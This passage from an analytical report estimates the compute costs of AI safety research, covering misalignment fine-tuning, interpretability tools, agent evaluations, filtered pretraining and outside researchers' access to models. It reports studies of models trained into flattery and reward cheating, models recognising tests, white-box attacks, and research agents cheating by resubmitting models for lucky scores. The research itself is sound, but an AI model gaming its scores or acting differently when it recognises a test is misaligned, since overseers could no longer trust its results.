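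A study needs many such runs to check whether the result depends on the data, the model or luck. A project with 12 datasets, five models and five random seeds (the starting numbers that determine, among other things, the order of the training examples) would need 300 runs, which would take between 100 and 375 GPU-hours and cost roughly $270 to $1,030. Testing adds to the cost. In the same paper, the broad test used 960 answers from each fine-tuned model, and a separate narrow test covered 400 prompts in each of 12 categories. The researchers used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge, so even a team with its own chips would have had an API bill.

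Researchers often cut the number of random seeds first when they move to larger models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used LoRA to give models several faults, including flattery and cheating on tasks to get a reward. It used five seeds per set-up for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters but only one at 70 billion, citing compute constraints. With one seed, nobody can tell how much of a difference between the 70-billion-parameter models comes from the method and how much from chance. Training in flattery took only about 20 examples, which the smaller models went through ten times. The larger models needed more passes over the data. For emergent misalignment, the number of passes rose from two to seven, so a 70-billion-parameter model would take 35 times as much computation as a 7-billion-parameter model on the same examples.

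Some faults are harder to train into a model than flattery. The team in Tübingen trained Qwen3.5-27B to mark when it recognised a test, and the largest training stage took about ten GPU-hours by the rough estimate given earlier, which is still only $27 of chip time. The researchers' salaries for a project like that will cost far more than the training runs.

### Training interpretability tools across a model's layers

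A model's internal activity at any one point is a long list of numbers, and a single number usually has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to break this activity down into parts that people can interpret. It takes the activity $x$ and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f(x)$ to zero. Training adjusts the matrices so that $\hat{x}$ stays close to $x$ while few entries are nonzero. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry will represent something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone of voice.

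For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum et al. (2024) at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the two smaller models and a few layers of the largest. Training one isn't very expensive. On eight TPUv3 chips, an older Google design, training an autoencoder with about 131,000 entries took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens, so the 8 billion tokens they used would take about 24 hours. Eight TPUv3s have about the same peak speed as one H100, so this is equivalent to roughly 24 H100-hours, or about $67.

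Before an autoencoder can be trained, the original model has to be run to produce the activity it learns from. For a 9-billion-parameter model and 8 billion tokens, that takes about 100 GPU-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed, several times as much as training the autoencoder. One pass produces the activity of every layer, so it makes sense to save all of it and train many autoencoders on it. But this requires a lot of storage. In Lieberum and colleagues' project, the activity at one point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model filled about 100 tebibytes, and the stored data totalled about 20 pebibytes, roughly 22 million gigabytes. They calculated that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than producing it again. They also needed to read more than a gibibyte per second from disk to keep a single training job busy, and they built a system of shared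 servers so that several jobs could use the same data. A university with enough GPUs but ordinary storage would have struggled to do the same.

The whole project used more than 20 per cent as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so by the usual formula its training took about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and a fifth of that is $6.3 \times 10^{22}$. On H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed, this would take about 44,000 GPU-hours and cost $120,000 at the October 2026 price, excluding storage. A complete set of interpretability tools can therefore cost more than training a small model from scratch, even though each tool is cheap.

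Outside groups didn't have to pay this, because Google released the results for anyone to use. Google did the same for its newer Gemma 3 models in 2025 with Gemma Scope 2, which covers models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). A researcher studying a Gemma model can download the tools and start with an experiment that costs a few dollars. Someone studying a different model, or one they have fine-tuned heavily, may have to train new tools.

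### Long tests of agents

An agent works on a task over many steps, so a single attempt can use as many tokens as thousands of ordinary answers. The best recent cost figures come from a mathematics test, which measures capability rather than safety, but a safety test that gave an agent as much time would cost about the same.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 unsolved mathematical problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave each of five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. Only GPT-6 Astra solved any, solving one for $218 and another for $247. Its other attempts ran out of budget, bringing its total cost to roughly $20,000. If all five models had used their full budgets, the benchmark would have cost $102,000. Failed attempts cost more than successful ones because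 the agent keeps working until it hits a limit.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with more money and with different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Four attempts solved the three additional problems, and they cost $363, $405, $617 and $1,384. The original limit of $300 per attempt would have stopped all four. Part of the improvement came from trying more than once, and some may have come from the changed set-ups, so the results don't isolate the effect of extra money. If this had been a safety test of whether the model could break into computer networks, a tester with the same limit would have reported that it could do two of the 68 tasks, when it could do at least five.

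High costs also make it hard to measure how often an agent does something rare. The earlier example needed 1,825 answers, costing $18, to estimate a 5 per cent rate to within one percentage point. The same number of agent attempts at $300 each would cost almost $550,000, so researchers run far fewer. If an agent makes 68 independent attempts and never tries to sabotage its task, the true rate of sabotage could still be as high as 4 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which would be a lot for a model that millions of people use.

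Marking the mathematics test costs almost nothing because the models write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Many safety tests are more expensive to mark. To find out whether an agent behaved deceptively, for example, someone has to read what it did or pay to have another model read it. Searching the records of the Hugging Face attack took about $400,000 worth of model access, more than Epoch AI's entire bill for GPT-6 Astra.

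A test also becomes less useful over time. Epoch AI expects solutions to end up in the training data of later models, which could then reproduce a memorized answer instead of solving the problem. By the end of October 2026, its benchmark page listed solutions to 17 of the problems, though AI systems may not have found all of them. Testers can leave out problems whose solutions might be in a model's training data, but they will eventually have to write new problems.

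### Why evaluation is getting dearer

It may seem odd that testing should become more expensive while token prices fall. Gundlach and colleagues separate the cost of reaching a fixed score from the cost of running whichever model is currently best. For the fixed score, they fit

$$\log P_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(S_i) + \beta_2 t$$

where $P_{it}$ is the cost of running model $i$ on a test at time $t$, and $S_i$ is its score. The logit stretches out the differences between scores close to 0 or 100 per cent. The coefficient $\beta_2$ then gives the change in cost over time for models that score equally well.

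Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five a year on GPQA-Diamond and about twelve a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software, was also about five a year, but it is based on only 13 data points, and its margin of error is so wide that the cost may not have fallen at all.

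The cost of running the best available model rose over the same period, by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The best models are often larger, and they write long chains of reasoning before answering. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, if the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the total cost rises tenfold. They found that some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified, although the average cost on that test stayed about the same. Running GPT-4 on an older test of how models handle very long texts cost the test's developers $5,000.

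A test that costs $1,000 today would cost $9,000 in two years if its cost tripled each year, and $324,000 if it rose 18-fold each year. Only five to seven models set a new record on each test during the period, so it would be unwise to project the trend far into the future. But Epoch AI's bills in 2026 fit the general pattern, and Gundlach and colleagues expected the problem to be worse for long agent tests, which their data did not cover.

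Rising costs at the frontier hurt some safety researchers much more than others. Researchers studying how a model comes to flatter its users can keep using last year's model, or a smaller new one that is just as good, and pay less each year. But checking whether the latest model can carry out a cyberattack requires testing that model, with enough time and money for it to show what it can do. Gundlach and colleagues observe that independent and academic groups already find such tests too expensive, and that private firms such as Artificial Analysis have taken over some of the work. These firms publish some of their results but make other information, such as past prices, hard to get.

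### Training a model from scratch

Fine-tuning can't answer questions about what a model learns during its initial training, such as whether removing dangerous material from the training data keeps a model from learning it. To find out, researchers have to train at least two models from scratch, one on the original data and one on the filtered data, and keep everything else the same.

In the $6ND$ rule for training, two of the six operations come from running the model forwards, with one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The other four come from working backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change. For 7 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens,

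$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (5 \times 10^{11}) = 2.1 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

An H100 has a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second at the usual precision. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run takes

$$\frac{2.1 \times 10^{22}}{0.4 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 14{,}700\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

With 128 chips, this would take just under five days. It would cost about $40,000 at $2.74 per chip per hour, $52,000 at the median advertised price and $88,000 at Amazon's price.

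*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering text related to biological weapons out of the training data would make open-weight models safer. The team, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, used 128 H100s to train several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Each full run took about 15,632 GPU-hours, which would cost about $43,000 at the October 2026 price.

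Their chips ran at 56 per cent of peak speed, well above the 40 per cent assumed above. At that speed, the formula gives only about 11,300 GPU-hours. Most of the difference probably comes from activation checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. This raises the computation required from six operations per parameter per token to about eight, and adjusting for it gives about 15,100 GPU-hours. A budget based on the simple formula could therefore be too low by more than a quarter, even for a team that uses its chips efficiently.

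Counting only FLOP also understates the resources used for filtering. A search for suspicious terms cleared more than 90 per cent of the documents, leaving the rest for a small language model to check. The team estimated that this model used 0.83 per cent as many FLOP as the main training run. But the whole filtering process occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half. If all of them were reserved throughout, that is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18 per cent of the GPU-hours in a training run. The term search runs on ordinary processors, so the H100s may have sat idle during that step, but a group renting the cluster would still have had to pay for them.

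A $476,000 compute contract covered all the pretraining runs, about eleven times what one run would cost at the October 2026 price. The contract's hourly price isn't public, so we can't calculate exactly how many hours the team used. They needed an unfiltered model for comparison and models with stronger and weaker filters, and they also experimented with other versions. To save compute for these, they stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the questions right on a public test of weapons-related biology knowledge. As a result, the models were not competitive with the best of their size.

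The unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the filtered ones 34 to 35 per cent on a version of the biology test that left out questions a model could answer from the choices alone. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The filtered models did as well as the original on unrelated tasks. They also withstood fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. However, they could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, so filtering does not protect a model that can search the internet.

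Attacking one of these models costs far less than making it. Even full fine-tuning on 300 million tokens would take about nine GPU-hours, or $24. Because O'Brien and colleagues released their models, another group can now try a new attack without first spending $43,000. This is a good argument for funding an expensive training run, but a weaker one if the team doesn't plan to share the models.

Scaling the experiment up to a model with ten times as many parameters usually requires about ten times as many tokens to make good use of them, so training costs about a hundred times as much. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens would take almost 1.5 million GPU-hours and cost about $4 million, and a fair comparison would need at least two such runs.

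### Costs side by side

The table uses $2.74 per GPU-hour except where a source gives its own cost. It leaves out salaries, storage and failed runs. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the researchers pay for tokens and don't see how many GPU-hours their experiments use.

| Experiment | Access needed | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,825 short answers from a model (illustrative) | API | Not visible | $18 |
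| Reading a 70-billion-parameter model's activity on 1,000 prompts (estimate) | Open weights | 0.1 | Under $1 |
| 3.4 million answers from a 32-billion-parameter model while altering its activity (estimate) | Open weights | About 300 | About $830 |
| One LoRA run to make a model misaligned, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* | Open weights | 0.3 to 1.25 | $1 to $3.40 |
| One sparse autoencoder, not counting the run that produces its data (Lieberum and colleagues) | Open weights | About 24 | About $67 |
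| Autoencoders across the Gemma 2 models (Lieberum and colleagues) | Open weights | Over 44,000 | Over $120,000 |
| One attempt at a long agent task (Epoch AI) | API | Not visible | Up to $300 |
| 68 agent tasks, one model, one attempt each (Epoch AI) | API | Not visible | About $20,000 |
| All attempts on those tasks with GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI) | API | Not visible | Over $220,000 |
| Training one 6.9-billion-parameter model (O'Brien and colleagues) | Training data and code | 15,632 | About $43,000 |
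| All pretraining runs in the filtering study (O'Brien and colleagues) | Training data and code | Not stated | $476,000 |
| Training one 70-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens (estimate) | Training data and code | About 1.5 million | About $4 million |

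## Whether lack of compute is what holds outside groups back

Many safety experiments cost between a few dollars and a few hundred, which a university team could pay from an ordinary grant. Others cost tens of thousands of dollars per run. Whether lack of compute holds outside groups back depends on which experiments they would do with more compute, and on whether they have everything else those experiments need. A group with a tiny fraction of a frontier lab's chips can still have enough for the questions it wants to study.

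### How big the gap is

The term "compute divide" comes from Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*. They looked at who published 171,394 papers at 57 leading computer science conferences before and after 2012, when a neural network trained on GPUs won a well-known image-recognition contest and the method suddenly became popular. They used conferences outside AI, which this hardly affected, to estimate what would otherwise have happened at AI conferences. Compared with that estimate, large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

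This is good evidence that AI research became more concentrated, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason. Ahmed and Wahed infer the role of compute from the words in papers. Over the same period, the firms were also hiring professors away from universities and building private datasets. The top universities gained nearly as much as the firms, even though Ahmed and Wahed describe them as short of compute and large datasets too. Their explanation is that firms with chips and data wanted to work with these universities' trained scientists.

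Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, measured hardware more directly. They studied 650 notable models. Among those in the top quarter for compute for their period, academic labs built about 65 per cent in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. In 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the main venues for machine learning, teams with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. Some industry teams had no more than academic teams, but about 30 per cent had more than the best-equipped academic team. The gap in model-building has probably widened since. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. Those figures cover notable models of every size, so they aren't exactly comparable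 with the earlier ones.

The figure of four GPUs for a typical academic comes from Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*. In April 2024 they surveyed 50 academic AI researchers, most of them PhD students, at 35 institutions. They recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, which may have attracted people with complaints. Respondents could typically use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and better-resourced respondents could keep them for weeks. Only 10 per cent had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre chip, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. About two-thirds rated their cluster at three out of five or lower, and 41 per cent said it could not run one job across several machines.

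Khandelwal and colleagues then measured how long it would take to train models on such hardware. With default settings, four A100s would take 41 days to train Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. The best combination of memory-saving and speed-up methods would cut that to 18 days, which saves more time than doubling the number of chips would. But even with the best settings, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 77 days on eight A100s, whereas the team that filtered biology text out of its training data could train a model of that size in about five days on 128 H100s.

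At the top end, one respondent mentioned a plan to provide 10,000 H100s for all Swiss universities. Renting those GPUs for three months at the October 2026 price would cost about $60 million. Anthropic spent more than 90 times that on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. By the rough estimate given earlier, its safety research alone used nearly three times as much compute as the Swiss plan would provide.

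### When a shortage of chips limits research

A shortage of chips limits a group only if more chips, with nothing else changed, would let it do more useful research. Suppose a group has $C$ GPU-hours and $S$ hours of an experienced supervisor's time each year, and each project takes $c$ GPU-hours and $s$ hours of supervision. If neither can replace the other, the number of projects it can finish in a year is

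$$\min\left(\frac{C}{c},\ \frac{S}{s}\right)$$

Suppose a group has 4,000 GPU-hours and 500 hours of supervision a year, and each of its fine-tuning projects needs 200 GPU-hours and 100 hours of supervision. It has enough compute for 20 projects but enough supervision for only five, so a second supervisor would double its output, while more compute would not increase it. But if the same group wanted to train a model from scratch, for a study like the one on filtered biology text, a single run would use almost four years of its compute, and more supervisors wouldn't help.

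Compute can replace some supervision. A student with plenty of it can try 50 settings instead of asking someone experienced which three are worth trying. Ahmed and Wahed's model of research assumes that more of any input always raises output. If that's right, extra compute always helps a little, and a funder only has to ask whether something else would help more.

Annual totals also don't show delays. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents sometimes waited two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines. Suppose a student runs ten one-hour experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. With a two-day wait for a GPU before each experiment, all ten would take about three weeks, compared with ten hours of computing if a GPU were always free. The student uses only ten GPU-hours either way, so total usage would make it look as if they needed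 very little compute.

### What researchers say they lack

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed AI researchers in the United States in the spring and summer of 2022 about what constrains their work. They received 410 complete responses, about two-thirds of them from academics, and 123 partial ones. Ninety per cent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

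CSET, the Georgetown University centre that ran the survey, concluded that policymakers can't treat compute as an all-purpose tool for influencing AI progress. That seems right for AI research as a whole, but the survey may understate the shortage in safety research today. It took place before ChatGPT came out, and it included people working on robotics and computer vision as well as language. It sampled people who had published at leading venues or already worked in the industry, so it would have missed anyone who had given up on the field because they lacked hardware. Asking about the success of finished projects also reveals little about projects that never started, since any finished project must have had enough compute. The heaviest users of compute were the most worried about not having enough, and a safety team training or steering large language models probably resembles them more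 than it resembles the average respondent.

In the same survey, 43 per cent of respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute over the previous two years, but 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised one. Recent safety papers fit this pattern. Short of compute, Heidari's team steered fewer models, and the team that studied consistency training used fewer random seeds on its largest models, but both still finished and published. In these cases the shortage made the results less certain, especially for the largest models, which usually matter most for safety.

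Some researchers could get more compute by applying for it. In Idle Words' *How to apply for and get compute grants (for students)*, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University says a few friends obtained more than 100,000 A100 GPU-hours with two to three weeks of work on applications. That is enough to run an eight-chip machine for about 17 months, and it would cover many fine-tuning studies. But going by peak speeds, an A100 is only about a third as fast as an H100, so the whole amount would be enough for only about two of the training runs in the biology-filtering study. The student is also well placed to apply. Many of the listed grants are for people at American institutions, and the larger ones require a lead applicant with a doctorate, so an independent researcher without a university would find it much harder.

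People who hire safety researchers mostly complain about a lack of experienced staff. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that technical organisations were short of senior people who could supervise others. Even with money available, each senior researcher could supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations hired people who needed hardly any supervision. The recommendations mentioned shared computing clusters only as a way for fellows to practise working on large codebases.

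*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from April 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. It projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, many of whom will seek supervision from the same small group of senior researchers. But the review relies partly on the MATS interviews, so it is not fully independent confirmation. Those interviews were also about talent, so the people interviewed were probably more likely to mention talent problems than a lack of compute. None of these studies surveyed safety researchers outside the labs on how compute ranks against supervision, staff and money, which is what a funder would most like to know.

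A general lack of money can also look like a lack of compute. A group with no cloud budget could rent an H100 if it had a few thousand dollars. Allen and Taufer report that the US National Science Foundation, a major funder of academic computing research, made about 20 per cent fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 per cent. An academic who loses a grant has less money for students, travel and chips, and may well prefer to choose which of these to cut.

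I think the evidence on supervisors is strong enough to rule out compute as the main constraint on the field as a whole. Particular teams may still be seriously short of compute, especially those that already have an experienced leader and want to work with large models.

### Whether small models are enough

If safety researchers could learn what they need from models with a few billion parameters, the hardware gap would matter much less. Such models fit on a single chip of a kind many universities own, and researchers can start plenty of work on them, such as building new tests and trying out ways to read a model's internal activity. A frontier lab could then try the most promising ideas on its own models.

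Four things have to hold for a finding about a small model to carry over to a large one:

- The large model shows the same behaviour, and for roughly the same reason. A small model may give a false answer because it doesn't know the truth, while a large one gives it to please the user, and training that fixes one problem may do nothing for the other.
- The method doesn't depend on the model being unable to do something. A test that works because small models can't recognise it will stop working on a model that can.
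- The two models have had similar training. A company's newest model may have gone through long training on agent tasks that no small open model has had.
- The measurement still means the same thing. If the large model gets nearly every question on a test right, the test can no longer show whether a method has improved it.

The best evidence that results can carry over to larger models comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used AI agents to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers then applied the best method for each kind to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In all ten cases the improvement held up on a test the agents had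 never seen, and it mostly held up when another AI system questioned the larger models over several turns of conversation.

This is encouraging, but the jump in size was small. Even the biggest of the larger models can't have had more than about 33 billion parameters, and a 700-billion-parameter model would be about 21 times that size. The agents also had to improve several tests at once. When they worked on only one, the gains did not carry over well even to other tests of the same misbehaviour.

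The study of consistency training gives a modest example of a recipe that did not carry over to larger models, which needed more passes over the training data before they became broadly misaligned. A team that developed its recipe on a small model and tried it only once on a large one might have wrongly concluded that large models resist this kind of training. The recipe was easy to fix once the researchers had the resources to try different settings on the larger models.

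Differences other than size can also stop a result from carrying over from one model to another. Steering for test awareness had different effects on different open models. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised far more tests than the previous version did, so a method that depends on the model not recognising a test could fail after one upgrade.

A sensible team would therefore develop an idea on a small model, then test it again at two or three larger sizes to see whether the effect shrinks as the models grow. Most of its experiments would need little compute, but the larger repeats would need a lot, and teams currently cut them. A funder could greatly affect how much people trust a result by paying for a few weeks on a larger machine, without buying the team a cluster.

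### When AI agents do the research

The argument about scarce supervisors assumes that people do the research. If AI agents could do it, an outside group could buy research labour through an API. It would then be limited by its budget for running agents and by the chips available for their experiments. In the formula above, agents would reduce $s$, the human time each project takes, so a group that had plenty of chips could run more projects until it ran short of them.

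Chen and colleagues' study is the strongest support for this view. For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, propose a training method, write it up as a short paper and submit its code to an automated check. If the code passed, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, which is similar to the H100 but has more memory. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data, and the program disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

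On each test $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 27 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. So an agent could not succeed by improving its result on one test and ignoring the others.

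For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not see their results and try again, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, which is a more surprising result for the argument about supervisors.

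This kind of search is also cheap. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, or a little over $200 at the H100 price, though an H200 costs somewhat more. The total is about what one of the researchers would earn in eight hours. Scoring the models and checking the code would add to this, but even if they doubled the total, a small nonprofit could afford it.

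Agents increase demand for chips much more than one would expect from the price. Someone who trained two models a day would take 15 working weeks to try 150 methods, but the agents did it in two days. A group that used agents this way all year would need many times more GPU-hours than before, even with the same staff. It would also pay more for bigger models. Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on a 72-billion-parameter model. At $4 an hour each, the agents alone would cost about $8,000, and every training run would need several chips.

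The study is weaker evidence about work that can't be scored automatically. People chose the ten problems, selected and checked the tests, and wrote the rules. The agents still needed some supervision while they worked, since 2.4 per cent of their attempts involved cheating. Most of the cheating consisted of resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, which sells access to the agents, though the researchers have published their code and benchmarks so that others can check the results.

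In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without a ready-made score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One was about how to describe and control the personas language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differs from the data a model for tabular data was trained on. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 each question, along with six days, $3,000 of API credit and additional credit for GPUs, and asked it for a paper good enough to publish at a top conference. Members of the original teams then reviewed the results.

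Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They fixed broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. When automated reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious problems in the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

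More compute would not have fixed these papers, because the agents finished with about 60 per cent of their API credit unspent. The agents lacked the judgement to abandon a weak approach or recognise when an experiment was too small, much the same skill that MATS Research's interviewees found scarce in people. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have favoured their own approach. A second attempt at one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

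The two studies have different implications for groups without a large inference budget (money for running models). A group working on an open question loses little by being unable to run dozens of agents for weeks, because a few thousand dollars was already more than the agents could use well. It can still gain a lot from one agent that handles the engineering, provided an experienced researcher decides what to try. On a problem with good tests, spending more on tokens and chips does improve results, because each extra agent can try more methods. Chen and colleagues also found signs that agents that shared their results did better than agents working alone. On such problems, a group that can pay for only one search will fall behind a lab that runs a hundred.

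Outside groups cannot run some of the most interesting searches, however much they spend. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65 per cent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Many nonprofits could afford the agents' work, but only Anthropic has the early version of the model.

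Costs will also rise if the misbehaviour takes longer to appear. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder problems to show up only when a model has worked on a task for days, so testing each attempted fix would need a long run. If each attempt took eight GPUs for a day instead of one GPU for half an hour, 150 attempts would need 28,800 GPU-hours and cost about $79,000 at the H100 price. A lab could pay for that search on each of the ten problems, but most of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, with four GPUs each, would need almost ten months of continuous use to finish the search for one problem.

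## Access to models, software and engineers

More chips would let an academic group finish such a search sooner but would not give the group access to the early version of Opus 4.8. How much a team can learn about a model depends first on how much of it the team can see and change. It also depends on software, engineers and permission, some of which cost much less to share than chips.

### What each kind of access allows

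*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that outsiders who can only send text to a model and read its answers will miss too much. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and they mostly find the failures they thought to look for. Thousands of ordinary prompts could fail to reveal a fault that appears only when the prompt contains one rare phrase. Someone with the weights can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output, and use that to search for inputs that cause failures. These searches often produce strings that look like gibberish, which a person would be very unlikely to try.

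Black-box testers see only a system's replies, so they also can't tell which part of the system produced them. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter.

The table follows Casper and colleagues' classification.

| Access | What the researcher gets | Research it permits |
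|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to any prompt | Standard tests, handwritten attacks, attacks borrowed from other models |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any procedure on the model, but no copy of the weights | Calculated attacks, reading and steering internal activity, fine-tuning |
| White-box | The weights themselves | The same research, on the researcher's own machines |
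| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, results of the lab's own tests | Tracing a fault to its cause, checking the lab's methods |

Other writers define these kinds of access differently. Charnock and colleagues, for example, count fine-tuning through a developer's interface as grey-box access, so an agreement with a lab should list the permitted operations instead of relying on the label. Researchers can also have outside-the-box access without the other kinds. The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had extensive outside-the-box access through transcripts and interviews, but could not run the main model.

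Casper and colleagues use flattery to show what white-box access adds. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the tester can only collect answers and look for a pattern. With white-box access, they can also train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model may have no usable record of the user's politics. This is stronger evidence against flattery than a set of answers with no visible pattern, but it isn't proof, because a better classifier might have succeeded.

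*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because black-box testing examines the actual system, works the same way on any model, and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper also claims that the test results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is too strong, because a model that recognises a test might answer differently outside it. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, often recognised when AISI was testing it.

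### What outside researchers can get

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) classifies 66 safety papers from 2020 to early 2023 to examine how access shapes research. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied only models built by the researchers' own organisation. Only one of the 18 academic papers did so, while ten used open models and five used an API. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone, nor did any of the 19 papers that tried to make models behave better. The sample started from papers by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two smaller organisations, so it probably overstates the labs' share of the field. The split between research areas is more informative, and it matches what one would expect from the table.

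A count of papers can't show which projects never happened, so Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all academics, said that access could decide whether they took on a project. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes models, and would have had to drop any project where fine-tuning wasn't practical. The largest open models didn't help because fine-tuning them was too expensive and complicated.

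Eight of the 12 also complained about missing information. In one published paper, this led to a mistake that more compute would not have prevented. The author explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human ratings of its answers, but learned after publication that the developer probably hadn't, which made the explanation irrelevant.

Bucknall and Trager want labs to offer a "research API" to people they trust. It would provide token probabilities, fine-tuning, information about how the lab trained each model, and sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. It would also keep old versions available. When a lab withdraws a model, researchers outside the lab can't repeat experiments on it. If they get a different result on its successor, they can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the new model behaves differently.

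Labs still offer the general public much less than this. NDIF's *The Fabric*, the website of a research service described below, lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as giving only black-box access. Some labs also give researchers API credits, which pay for more queries but don't provide deeper access. In 2026, labs gave deeper access mostly to organisations they had chosen, such as METR and the evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends a programme with an independent mediator. A mediator could stop a company from choosing its own critics, but the company would still have to agree to take part.

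### Whether open-weight models are close enough

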